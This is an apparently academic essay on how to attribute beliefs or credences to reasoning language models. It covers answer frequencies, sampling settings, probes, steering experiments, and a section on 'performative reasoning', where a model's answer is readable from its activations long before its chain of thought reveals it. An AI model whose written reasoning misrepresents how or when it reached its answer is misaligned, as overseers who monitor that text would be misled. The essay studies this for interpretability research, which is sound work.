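In the simplest case, the model answers at once and only "yes" and "no" are possible. If the logit is 0.847 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then at a temperature of 1, "yes" has weight e^0.847 = 2.33 and "no" has weight e^0 = 1, so the probability of "yes" is 2.33 / 3.33 = 70%. Dividing the logits by the temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T.

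| Temperature | Odds of "yes" against "no" | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.53 to 1 | 60.4% |
| 1 | 2.33 to 1 | 70.0% |
| 0.6 | 4.10 to 1 | 80.4% |
| 0.2 | 69.2 to 1 | 98.6% |

The model has learned the same things in every row. Keeling and Street argue that if a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, so a setting the user picks can't determine whether they are 0.60 or 0.99.

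In a reasoning model, temperature acts on every token of the chain, so its effect on the answers depends on where the chain forks. If each choice in the example with two approaches is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds at each fork. The first approach then has a 69.2% chance instead of 60%, and it leads to "yes" 98.8% of the time instead of 90%. The other approach leads to "yes" 30.8% of the time instead of 40%. The total chance of "yes" is 0.692 × 0.988 + 0.308 × 0.308, or 77.9%. For the model that answers at once, it would be 84.5%. Two models with the same 70/30 split at one temperature can therefore differ at another, and no simple formula converts the answer distribution at 0.6 into the one at 1.

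The sampling method raises the same problem. With top-p sampling, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. In the single-token case, a threshold of 0.6 leaves only "yes", because its probability is 70%, so all 100 runs agree. In a chain, a threshold of 0.95 would remove an approach with a 4% chance, along with every answer that only this approach could reach. Top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens, has similar effects.

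### Greedy decoding and the standard settings

As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and counting answers would assign a credence of 1 to a model that had 0.70 at the ordinary temperature. Greedy decoding can also produce the answer that sampling gives less often. Suppose 55% of chains take an approach that ends in "no" 55% of the time, and 45% take one that ends in "yes" 95% of the time. Sampling gives "yes" in 67.5% of runs (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.95). Greedy decoding takes the more common approach, then the more common answer within it, and so gives "no" in every run.

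A defender of the distribution view could choose one decoding setting as the standard and say that the model's credence is the distribution of answers it would give at that setting, even if the company that runs the model never uses it. This view is more plausible than saying that the belief changes with the setting, since a technician could then make the model certain by changing the setting, without giving it any evidence. On the standard-setting view, greedy decoding is a policy for choosing what to say. A forecaster follows the same policy if she thinks rain is 70% likely and says "rain" whenever she is allowed only one word. A model limited to greedy decoding never writes the other chains, but that is no objection, because a disposition can exist without ever being exercised.

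Keeling and Street propose such a standard. They set the temperature to 1, which is typically its value in training, and top-p to 1, so that any token can be drawn in proportion to its probability. The sample then reflects the probabilities that the model learned, without sharpening them or excluding unlikely tokens. This answers the objection that all settings are equally arbitrary.

The standard is difficult to apply to current reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. An outsider can therefore count how often Astra gives each answer but can't choose the temperature or top-p. Researchers can choose these settings for open models, but they often use the ones the developers recommend. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in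 Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b with both settings at 1, and Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. This was reasonable for their purpose of predicting errors, but 80% agreement from Qwen would not be the same evidence about credence as 80% agreement from gpt-oss-20b.

### Why frequencies should track credences at all

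Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real psychological state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what it does. They know of no mechanism that would guarantee, even at the standard settings, that such a state shows up as the frequency of a model's answers. They leave open that someone may identify one and advise caution until then.

The way models learn suggests a partial answer for models trained only to predict text. Training penalises such a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question say "yes". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.76. Matching the frequency exactly gives the lowest possible average. Training therefore connects the model's probabilities to something in the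 world, but that something is how often people write "yes", and they may write it often for reasons other than its being true.

Reasoning models go through further training that rewards correct final answers, which weakens even this connection. Imagine questions on which "yes" is right 70% of the time, where the model cannot tell which ones. A model that always says "yes" scores 0.70 points per question on average. A model that says "yes" in 70% of runs scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The reward favours the model that never varies, even though both should have a credence of 0.70. Real training evidently doesn't go this far, since reasoning models do vary, but it pushes frequencies towards 0% and 100% even when the evidence is no stronger. It also undermines the case for a temperature of 1, which assumed that the probabilities at that setting are the model's estimates of what comes next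 in a text.

It is also hard to say where the credence would be. The network computes the probability of the next token and never computes the sum over chains. The figure of 0.70 follows from the weights, but no run needs to use it. For a dispositionalist this may not matter, since a vase is fragile without containing any record of how likely it is to break. A representationalist would want to find an internal state that encodes the 0.70 and affects what the model does. The activations that Zur and colleagues used to predict a model's uncertainty are a candidate.

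### Frequency and mean credence

The clearest reason to distinguish frequency from credence is that a model's outputs can provide both, and the two can differ. In the invented example, the 70 runs that answer "yes" state a credence of 0.9 in "yes", and the 30 that answer "no" state a credence of 0.1 in "yes". The mean credence in "yes" is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, while the frequency of "yes" is 0.70.

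The gap is small here, but it can be large. If every run of another model concludes that the answer is 60% likely to be yes, and the user wants one word, the answer will be "yes" in all 100 runs. The frequency of "yes" is then 1, while the mean credence is 0.60. Treating the frequency as the credence would wrongly imply that the model is certain. A one-word answer shows which side of 50% the credence falls on, so the frequency of "yes" measures how often the credence is above 50%.

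The share of runs that answer "yes" can stay fixed while the model's mean credence changes, and it can even move in the opposite direction. Suppose half of a model's runs conclude 51% and half conclude 49%. The model says "yes" in 50% of runs, and its mean credence is 50%. If new evidence raises the first group to 52% and the second to 49.9%, the share stays at 50% although credence has risen in every run. If instead the first group drops to 30% and the second rises to 50.1%, the share is still 50%, but the mean credence falls to about 40%.

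Hedged answers cause trouble for the same reason. Keeling and Street point out that a model may give 70% probability to "yes" and 12% to "probably", with no obvious way to turn these into one number. The percentages measure how often the model would choose a word, while the words express degrees of confidence. Their objection is to reading credences directly off token probabilities, but it applies equally to 100 runs of which 70 end in "yes" and 12 in "probably". Counting the "probably" runs as "yes" ignores the doubt the model expressed, and excluding them discards 12 of the 100 runs.

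The natural fix is to replace the frequency of answers with the mean credence over runs. This keeps what is attractive about the distribution view, since the mean is as stable as the frequency and belongs to no particular run. For the model whose every run says 60%, the mean is 0.60, which is surely right. But the mean relies on stated confidence, so if every run in the invented example says 90% merely out of habit, that error carries over into the 0.66. The mean can also hide disagreement between runs, because 100 runs that each say 66% have the same mean as the divided runs in the example.

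Existing methods for combining runs differ on this point. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) took up to 16 chains per question and compared answer frequency with a method that adds up the stated confidence behind each answer and rescales the totals to sum to 1. On the invented example, that method gives 63 points to "yes" (70 × 0.9) and 27 to "no" (30 × 0.9), so "yes" gets 63 / 90 = 0.70, the same as its frequency. This differs from the mean credence of 0.66 because the method ignores the 10% that each run left for the opposite answer. In the experiment, it did even worse than plain frequency as a measure of confidence. The best-performing approach had each run spread its probability over several candidate answers, which provides the information needed to calculate a true mean credence.

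Del and colleagues tested how well agreement between runs and stated confidence distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, separately and together. They used three reasoning models and 17 sets of questions in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities. They scored each method by its concordance, which is how often it gave a correctly answered question higher confidence than a wrongly answered one, on a scale of 100. In mathematics, the stated confidence of one run scored 71.3. With eight runs, the average stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer scored 81.4, and agreement between runs scored 79.4. An equal mixture of the two signals scored 84.2 with two runs. In the other sciences and the humanities, the mixture with two runs also beat either signal with eight, but by smaller margins.

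Two runs of the mixture beat eight runs of either agreement or stated confidence alone, which suggests that each signal contains information the other lacks. For instance, a run's stated confidence may reflect a shaky step in its own working, but not what happened in the other runs. If the two signals were noisy readings of one credence, sampling more runs should have reduced the noise in each and left less to gain from mixing them. The results concern whether answers were correct, so they don't show which signal is closer to the model's credence. They do count against the simple version of the distribution view, which holds that the frequency contains everything there is to know about the model's confidence.

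*CALIBER* (2026) draws a related distinction between confidence before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, a model can estimate the chance that a run sampled from it will solve the problem. Afterwards, it can estimate whether the particular answer it has reached is correct. The first is a forecast about the model's own performance, and a model could make it accurately without holding any opinion on the question. (Whether a run can report how its fellow runs would answer is a separate matter.)

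### Doubt or human disagreement

A 70/30 split may not reflect doubt. When asked to name a film by David Fincher, a model will answer *Fight Club* in some runs, *Seven* in others and *Zodiac* in others. The answers differ in meaning, so semantic entropy is high, but the model need not be unsure about anything, because the question has several right answers. A split on a yes/no question is harder to interpret when people disagree about the answer.

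Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied questions of this sort in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people judged each item. In two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, people read a sentence and decide whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it, or may or may not be true. Careful readers can differ on, for example, whether "A man is performing" follows from "A man is holding a guitar on a stage". In the third part, αNLI, people choose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations.

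The experimenters gave the items to seven open reasoning models and compared each model's probabilities with the proportions of people who chose each label. Reasoning brought the two closer for nearly every model, but it did not always improve accuracy, measured against the single correct label. After reasoning, one version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 73.4% to 67.2% accuracy on MNLI, while its distance from the human proportions fell from 0.080 to 0.072, where 0 is a perfect match.

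To measure the chain's influence, the experimenters gave each model chains that the other models had written. If the chain settles everything, different models should give the same probabilities after reading the same chain. The chain did settle the top answer almost entirely, accounting for about 99% of the variation in accuracy on MNLI. But the model accounted for 83% of the variation in how well the probabilities matched the human proportions, and the chain for only 9%. In the other two parts, the model's share was 68% and 77%. When the experimenters cut the MNLI chains short, the chain's share of the variation in accuracy was 38% with eight tenths of the text and 65% with nine tenths, so much of its influence on accuracy came with the conclusion stated at the end.

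Long chains, then, are good at settling on one option and poor at adjusting the probabilities of the rest. This is indirect evidence about the distribution view, because the experimenters took the probabilities from the first token of the answer after one chain instead of sampling many runs and counting the answers. The finding does suggest that the leftover probabilities at the end of a single run are a poor measure of a model's doubt, since they mostly reflect tendencies the model has regardless of the chain. A defender of the distribution view would say that this is why one has to sample many chains. One could test whether sampling works better by collecting 100 runs on each ChaosNLI item and comparing the split in their answers with the split among the 100 people.

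Suppose the splits matched, so that 70 people and 70 runs said that the second sentence follows. The model might be 70% confident that it follows. Or it might have learned how people divide over such sentences and be reproducing that division, with each run answering as one person might. Training on human text would produce this second pattern even if the model had no doubt about the answer. Similarly, a well-informed pollster can be certain that 70% of voters support a policy without being 70% sure that the policy is right.

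The two explanations predict different behaviour in a bet. Suppose the model is offered a ticket that pays a dollar if most of the 100 annotators chose "follows". A model that knows how people divide should pay nearly the full dollar, because it expects about 70 of them to have chosen "follows", well over half. A model that is itself unsure how to read the sentence, and expects most people to read it correctly, should pay around 70 cents. The two kinds of model should also respond differently to evidence. If the user adds that the man is in the middle of a song, a model in doubt should move towards "follows" in nearly every run. A model asked to predict how annotators who never saw that detail divided should keep the same split as before.

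## Belief as a disposition held before reasoning starts

A model may know how annotators divide over a sentence, or be unsure how to read it, before it writes any reasoning. On the prior-disposition view, the model's belief is the state it is in after reading the prompt, which favours one answer or leaves the question open. The chain of thought that follows may report this belief, fail to report it, or replace it.

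### Remembering and working out

People believe many things they are not thinking about. In one of the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on religion and philosophy, the speaker reports having believed for years that Rome dates from 753 BC, without always thinking about it. Someone with this belief who needs the date might work it out by remembering that the first Olympic Games were in 776 BC and that Rome came a little later. She already believed the date before she started reasoning, and the reasoning helped her recall it.

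A reasoning model may hold a belief before it starts reasoning. If it writes three paragraphs about Sydney and Melbourne before naming Canberra as the capital of Australia, those paragraphs probably did not create its belief. The single-run view, that the reasoning in a run creates the belief, is more convincing for a multiplication that nobody has worked out yet.

In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a "dispositional belief" from a "disposition to believe". Someone who learned the date of Rome's founding at school has a dispositional belief, because the date is in her memory and she only has to recall it. Someone who has not yet multiplied 37 by 48 has at most a disposition to believe that the product is 1,776. Given a minute, both people will answer correctly, so their answers alone don't show which of them had a belief beforehand.

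Some cases fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that there are eight planets. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, and so on, without storing each claim separately. Perhaps a person believes a claim if it follows quickly from something she has stored. Quickness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what she believes in this way and what she could merely work out. For a reasoning model, the amount of reasoning an answer takes is a rough guide to whether the model already believed it. An answer it can give at once may count as a prior belief, but it is much harder to make that case for one that takes 10,000 tokens of algebra.

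On this view, a run can also reach a conclusion the model does not believe. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. He argues that the person's judgment in the moment differs from their dispositional belief, and that it is not quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. Likewise, a run that ends in "no" might be a judgment that doesn't match how the model is otherwise disposed to treat the question.

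### Reading the answer before the first step

If a model has a belief before it reasons, its activations at that point should contain some sign of it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for one at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which reason step by step when prompted but were not trained as reasoning models.

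For each model and each of four yes/no tasks, the experimenters collected answers to 500 questions at a temperature of 0.7. They averaged the activations that came before "yes" answers, averaged those that came before "no" answers, and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

This is a difference-of-means probe. To predict the answer to a new question, it measures the cosine of the angle between w and the activation x for that question. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (3, 2) before "yes" and (1, 2) before "no", so w is (2, 0). A question with activation (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8, and one with activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6. The probe therefore ranks the first question as more likely to end in "yes".

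They scored the probes on another 500 questions by AUC (area under the curve). AUC equals concordance, which here is how often a "yes" question outscores a "no" question. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Task | Example | Average AUC (range) | Average change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Could someone at Iwo Jima speak into an iPhone? | 0.996 (0.988–1.000) | +1.2 points |
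| Social judgments | Is keeping things clean appropriate? | 0.996 (0.993–0.998) | −0.2 points |
| Sports | Is it plausible that Mbappé "went in studs up"? | 0.910 (0.808–0.961) | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.748 (0.688–0.878) | +9.7 points |

The probes predicted the model's answers, including the wrong ones. After reasoning, Gemma 2 2B answered only 77% of the anachronism questions correctly. A probe that detected real anachronisms would have mispredicted the model on the other 23%, but the actual probe had an AUC of 0.997, so it must have predicted the mistakes as well. This matters for the prior-disposition view because a belief must be able to be false.

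The low probe scores on logical deduction fit Audi's distinction, but only loosely. A model can recognise that an iPhone does not belong in 1945 as it reads the sentence, but it may have to work out the order of the books. However, reasoning helped nearly as much on sports as on logic, even though the sports probes were far better. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on logic, more than any other model, but its logic probe was also the best of the five, at 0.878. Its starting state may have contained more about the eventual answer than the model could express without reasoning.

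Cox and colleagues also tested whether the models needed their chains. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers, replaced the reasoning with "...", and asked for the answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Altering the chain to imply the wrong answer had a larger effect, and on anachronisms it changed between 52% and 78% of answers. The models could usually reach the answer without the chain, but a bad argument could change their answer, as it can with people.

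### Pushing a model towards the other answer

A probe can succeed by detecting something that correlates with the answer but doesn't affect it. To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the experimenters used steering, adding a multiple of w, αw, to the model's activations at one layer for every token after the prompt. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". For comparison, they also steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. These changed some answers too, because a strong enough push in any direction damages a model's reasoning and leaves it guessing. Steering along w changed more answers in every model and task, and the gap was widest in the larger models.

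In some of the steered chains, the model invented facts to support the new answer. In one, it justified a "yes" about a basketball play by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other chains, the facts were right but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand and then rejected the statement that they were.

Cox and colleagues take the invented facts as a sign that the model could still reason, because it chose falsehoods that supported its conclusion. It did this in some chains, but probably not most. In a random sample of 200 steered chains, a language model judged that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, and 40 had true premises that didn't support it.

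The steering also continued through the tokens of the final answer, so it may have pushed the model towards the word "yes" at the end, whether or not it also changed an opinion the model had at the start. The paper acknowledges this and suggests stopping the steering before the answer. A more direct test of the prior-disposition view would change only the activations on the prompt.

The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, their one reasoning model. Its probes had a considerably lower AUC on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering changed its answers barely more than the random directions did, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model rely more on its chain of thought. If so, the early signal on anachronisms predicted the answer but did little to produce it.

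### Deciding to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger early signals in two models that do have reasoning training, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a request and a list of tools, such as a function that looks up the weather, and the model had to decide whether to call one. The researchers trained probes to predict the decision from activations just before the first reasoning token. The AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and prompt set, and above 0.95 in three of them.

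The decision that a probe read before the reasoning agreed with the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time, and the final reading matched what the model did almost perfectly. So most chains ended where the starting state pointed, though a sizeable minority did not. (In between, the readings became less accurate, with a dip about 5% of the way through the chain.)

According to the paper's summary, steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions. In its detailed results for the strongest steering with reasoning switched on, the range is 11% to 79%. The lowest figure is for making GLM-Z1-9B drop a tool call on one set of prompts, and the highest is for making it add one on the other set. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it argued in its reasoning for setting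 the volume to 100, then did so. As a check, the experimenters steered with a true/false direction from an unrelated task, which changed no decisions.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned than when it did not. On one set of prompts, the strongest push towards a tool call changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. The experimenters applied the push throughout the output as well as to the prompt, so a long chain of reasoning may simply have given the push more chances to take effect. Like the previous experiment, this one shows that a direction found in the starting state can affect the outcome, but not how much the starting state affects it by itself.

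A decision to call a tool is also not quite a belief. It may rest on a belief, such as that none of the available tools can play music, but it may be only a habit of calling tools when a request looks a certain way. The prompt also often makes clear whether a tool suits the request, which could explain why early signals are so strong here. Results from GPT-OSS 20B support this explanation. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that its tool decisions were highly predictable before reasoning, while the logic, sports and social answers in the other experiment were much less predictable. However, its early readings agreed less with the end of the chain than those of the other two models.

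### The car-wash question

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) reproduced in Qwen3-8B a mistake that had appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, without repeating either of these probe experiments. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo asked the question with five different system prompts, each with reasoning on and off. For each of the ten combinations, Jo sampled 20 runs and added one with greedy decoding. Of the 210 runs, 194 recommended walking, 10 driving and 6 neither.

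Nine of the ten runs that recommended driving had reasoning switched on. The benefit of reasoning initially looked much larger because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut many chains off before they reached an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 85% and 100% of the sampled reasoning runs recommended walking, depending on the system prompt.

Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in English about another model's activations. Its answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. On activations that included the answer itself, it identified "walk" in 2 of 16 runs when the question was open and in 11 of 16 when the question included both options. On activations from unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23, so a "walk" reading carries some information.

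Just before the answer, the oracle read "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking and in 5 of 6 that recommended driving. This suggests that in the few successful runs the model overcame a tendency towards the wrong answer, but the readings come from late in the chain and can't show what the model believed at the start. At the beginning of the reply, the oracle read "walk" in 6 of the 16 walking runs. The 16 walking runs came from only two system prompts, each with reasoning on and off. Runs with the same set-up should begin in nearly the same state, so these readings provide much less evidence than 16 independent ones would. Jo calls the activation results preliminary. The 20 runs per set-up are more useful because they show how firmly a model can favour one answer while still sometimes giving the other.

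### One starting state and two answers

The prior-disposition view has a basic difficulty when runs disagree, and it follows from how a language model works.

1. Before the model draws its first reasoning token, its activations depend only on its weights and the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a model begins every new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones.
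2. All runs of one prompt therefore share the same starting state, apart from rounding differences in the hardware.
3. Any belief in that state is present both in the runs that end in "yes" and in the runs that end in "no".
4. The belief therefore cannot explain why one run ended in "yes" and another in "no". The random draws explain that.

A belief doesn't have to explain every difference between runs. A coin weighted to land heads 70% of the time has the same weighting on every toss. The weighting explains why about 70 of 100 tosses land heads, but not why a particular toss lands tails. On the prior-disposition view, there are two main possibilities for what the shared state contains.

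The first possibility is that the disposition contains one answer. If the model in the invented example already believed "yes", then 30 of its 100 runs ended by contradicting its starting belief. This is conceivable, since people sometimes reason themselves out of things they know. The runs that depart from the belief may even be the better ones, like the few that told the user to drive. They could also be the majority, if a model with a wrong first impression believed "no" at the start and reasoned its way to "yes" in 70 of 100 runs.

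In a sense, the starting belief would also persist in the runs that contradict it, because later tokens cannot change the activations on the prompt, which stay in the cache until the run ends. But by then the cache also contains the conclusion "no", which may influence what the model says next more than the earlier state does. If the earlier state no longer affects what the model does, it is hard to see why it should count as what the model believes.

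The second possibility is that the state contains a propensity to answer "yes" in 70% of runs. The prior-disposition view is then very close to the distribution view. Both would assign the same number, and they would differ only over whether the belief is the pattern of answers or the internal state that produces it. A similar choice arises with salt, because its tendency to dissolve in water is distinct from the crystal structure that explains that tendency.

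Audi's distinction is also a problem for this second possibility, because a propensity to reach "yes" by reasoning may be only a disposition to believe it. The starting state may not even contain anything about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program whose many separate strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in almost every game, although no part of the program represents that aim. In the invented example, the 70/30 split came from an early choice between two approaches, and a model could prefer one approach without having any belief about which answer either would lead to.

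A defender could say instead that the state contains a credence, such as the 0.55 that the model gives when forced to answer at once. This credence can stay fixed while the answers vary. But every run in the example ends 90% sure of "yes" or of "no", so all 100 runs would depart from the starting belief. (How far the forced answer can differ from the answer distribution is a separate matter.)

Each question must be run several times to tell whether a probe reads the model's usual answer or how often the model gives that answer. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report repeated runs.

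Their high scores are, however, evidence that the answers did not vary much from run to run. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 70% of runs on half of a test's questions and "no" in 70% of runs on the other half, and the experimenters sample one run per question. A perfect reading of the starting state would give every yes-leaning question the same score and every no-leaning question a lower one. It would rank a "yes" run above a "no" run with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the two would tie with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Counting ties as half, the best possible AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

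With an average AUC of 0.996 on anachronisms and social judgments, few of those questions can have had a split close to 70/30. The best evidence that models have an answer before they reason therefore comes from questions on which their runs would almost always agree, and the three views mostly lead to the same conclusion on those questions. The AUC of 0.748 on logical deduction is harder to interpret. The answers may have varied a lot between runs, or the starting state may have determined them in a way the probe could not detect.

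A suitable experiment would run each question 100 times and compare the probe's score with the share of "yes" answers. If the starting state contains a single answer, the scores should fall into two groups, even for questions with a 60/40 split. If it contains a propensity, the scores should rise gradually with the share of "yes" answers.

### Four standards for a belief

Even a starting state that reliably predicts the answer might not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a different degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

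Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to know. The starting states are fairly accurate on anachronisms and social judgments. Probes trained on them predict the models' answers almost perfectly, and those answers were right between 67% and 89% of the time. On logical deduction, it is unclear what a model should already know, and there is no particular reason to expect a belief about a sum to be accurate before one has done the sum.

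Coherence means that the representation should be logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier probes that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but whose accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. Cox and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options, which rules out a simple preference for option A, but they didn't negate or reword their questions. One could ask whether a sentence contains an anachronism and then whether it is free of anachronisms. If the starting state contains a belief about the sentence, the predicted answer should switch between "yes" and "no".

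Uniformity means that the same method of reading should work across subjects. The evidence for it here is weak, because the experimenters trained a separate probe for every model and task. If a model had a general representation of truth, a probe built on sports questions would also work on social ones. Steering with an unrelated true/false direction never changed a tool decision. This supports the view that the tool-call direction was specific, but it also suggests that the direction is not part of a general system for representing what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, so better methods might find a common pattern that simple probes miss.

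Use means that the model should rely on the representation in the way one relies on a belief. Steering is the natural test, and it worked in the instruction-tuned models and for tool calls, although the experimenters also steered the rest of the output. Both experiments also examined how steering changed the chain of thought, but neither tested whether it changed the model's answers to related questions, which a belief should also affect. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If an experimenter pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper. The equivalent test for a starting state would be to change the model's apparent answer to one question, then see whether it makes different choices on another question that depends on the first.

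These standards apply to a model at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should cohere over a conversation, although they suggest that some should perhaps stay stable as new information comes in. Defenders of the prior-disposition view need to answer this question, because the model may abandon the belief they attribute to it at the start of a run without learning anything new about the world.

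### A game of twenty questions

Murray Shanahan uses the game of twenty questions to show how easily people can imagine an earlier mental state that never existed. The user tells a chatbot to think of an object and asks it yes/no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. If it has said that the object is an animal, is larger than a dog and lives in Africa, it might name an elephant the first time and a giraffe the second.

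Both replies began from the same conversation and activations, so the chatbot had not committed to either animal, even though it had behaved until then as if it had a particular one in mind. The same could be true of a factual question. One run might begin "I remember that the answer is yes" and another "I remember that the answer is no", although each reads like a report of an existing belief.

The comparison has limits. No animal was the correct choice, whereas training may well have given the chatbot a definite answer about the capital of Australia. Models also sometimes settle on a word before they write it, as Claude did with its rhyme for the line about the carrot. A reasoning model can also choose "elephant" in its chain before it answers the first question. If the software keeps that chain in the conversation, regenerating the last reply will probably give an elephant each time, but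 the choice may be lost if the chain is deleted.

Regenerating the reply is therefore a simple way to test a claimed memory. If a model names Canberra every time, it may well have had that answer before it started reasoning. If it claims to remember that the answer is yes in 70 runs and no in 30, the wording of any one run is poor evidence that it was recalling anything.

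## Whether reasoning produces the answer or reports one already held

A model that writes "I remember that the answer is yes" may be choosing the answer as it writes. It may also write as though it were still weighing the options long after its answer has settled.

If a chain of thought only reports an answer the model already held, that supports the prior-disposition view, because the belief came before the reasoning. If the chain produces the answer, there was no earlier answer to believe, which supports the other two views. A chain can also do both, by reaching an answer in its first few sentences and then continuing as if the question were open. That answer comes before most of the reasoning but is still produced during the run. So it matters when the answer settles, which researchers have tried to determine by reading the answer partway through a chain and by rerunning the rest of the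 chain to see what answer it reaches.

### Reading the answer partway through

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions that usually take several steps to answer.

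They cut each chain at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, from the part before the cut. They used a probe on the activations, a forced answer (f_t) and a text monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text before the cut. It named the option the first model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A" if the text did not show one.

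An attention probe weights every token so far, averages their activations using those weights, and computes a probability for each option from the average. It predicted R1's answers on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions in the chain, compared with 32% for a probe on single tokens. So most single tokens did not carry the answer in a form that a simple probe could read. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, about the same as guessing, which suggests that the real probe was reading the answer from R1 rather than solving the questions independently.

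On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe already gave one option over 90% probability at the end of the prompt, and this did not change during the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

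Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against position in the chain, smoothed the curves, and compared their slopes in steps of 5% of the chain. The performativity rate is the average difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 70% to 95% over a chain, and the monitor's from 10% to 90%. With position running from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.80, so the rate is 0.55. In this case, the probe could mostly read the answer at the start, while the text revealed it later. If both accuracies rise by 50 points, the rate is 0.

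| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond means that each stretch of text helped the monitor about as much as it helped the probe. R1 could still have had an answer at the start, because two curves that rise in parallel with a gap between them also have a rate of 0. At the start of the chain, the probe and the forced answer both missed R1's eventual answer in about 40% of cases, whereas two independent guesses would both miss 56% of the time. Some of R1's answers to hard questions were therefore also readable early. The contrast between the two sets of questions is less clear for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about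 half its rate on MMLU-Redux and well above 0.

The rate also depends on how late in the text the model states an answer. The monitor's instructions were to treat a survey of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A model that reviews all four options before naming one will therefore look performative if its answer was readable during the review, even if it would have switched on finding a better option.

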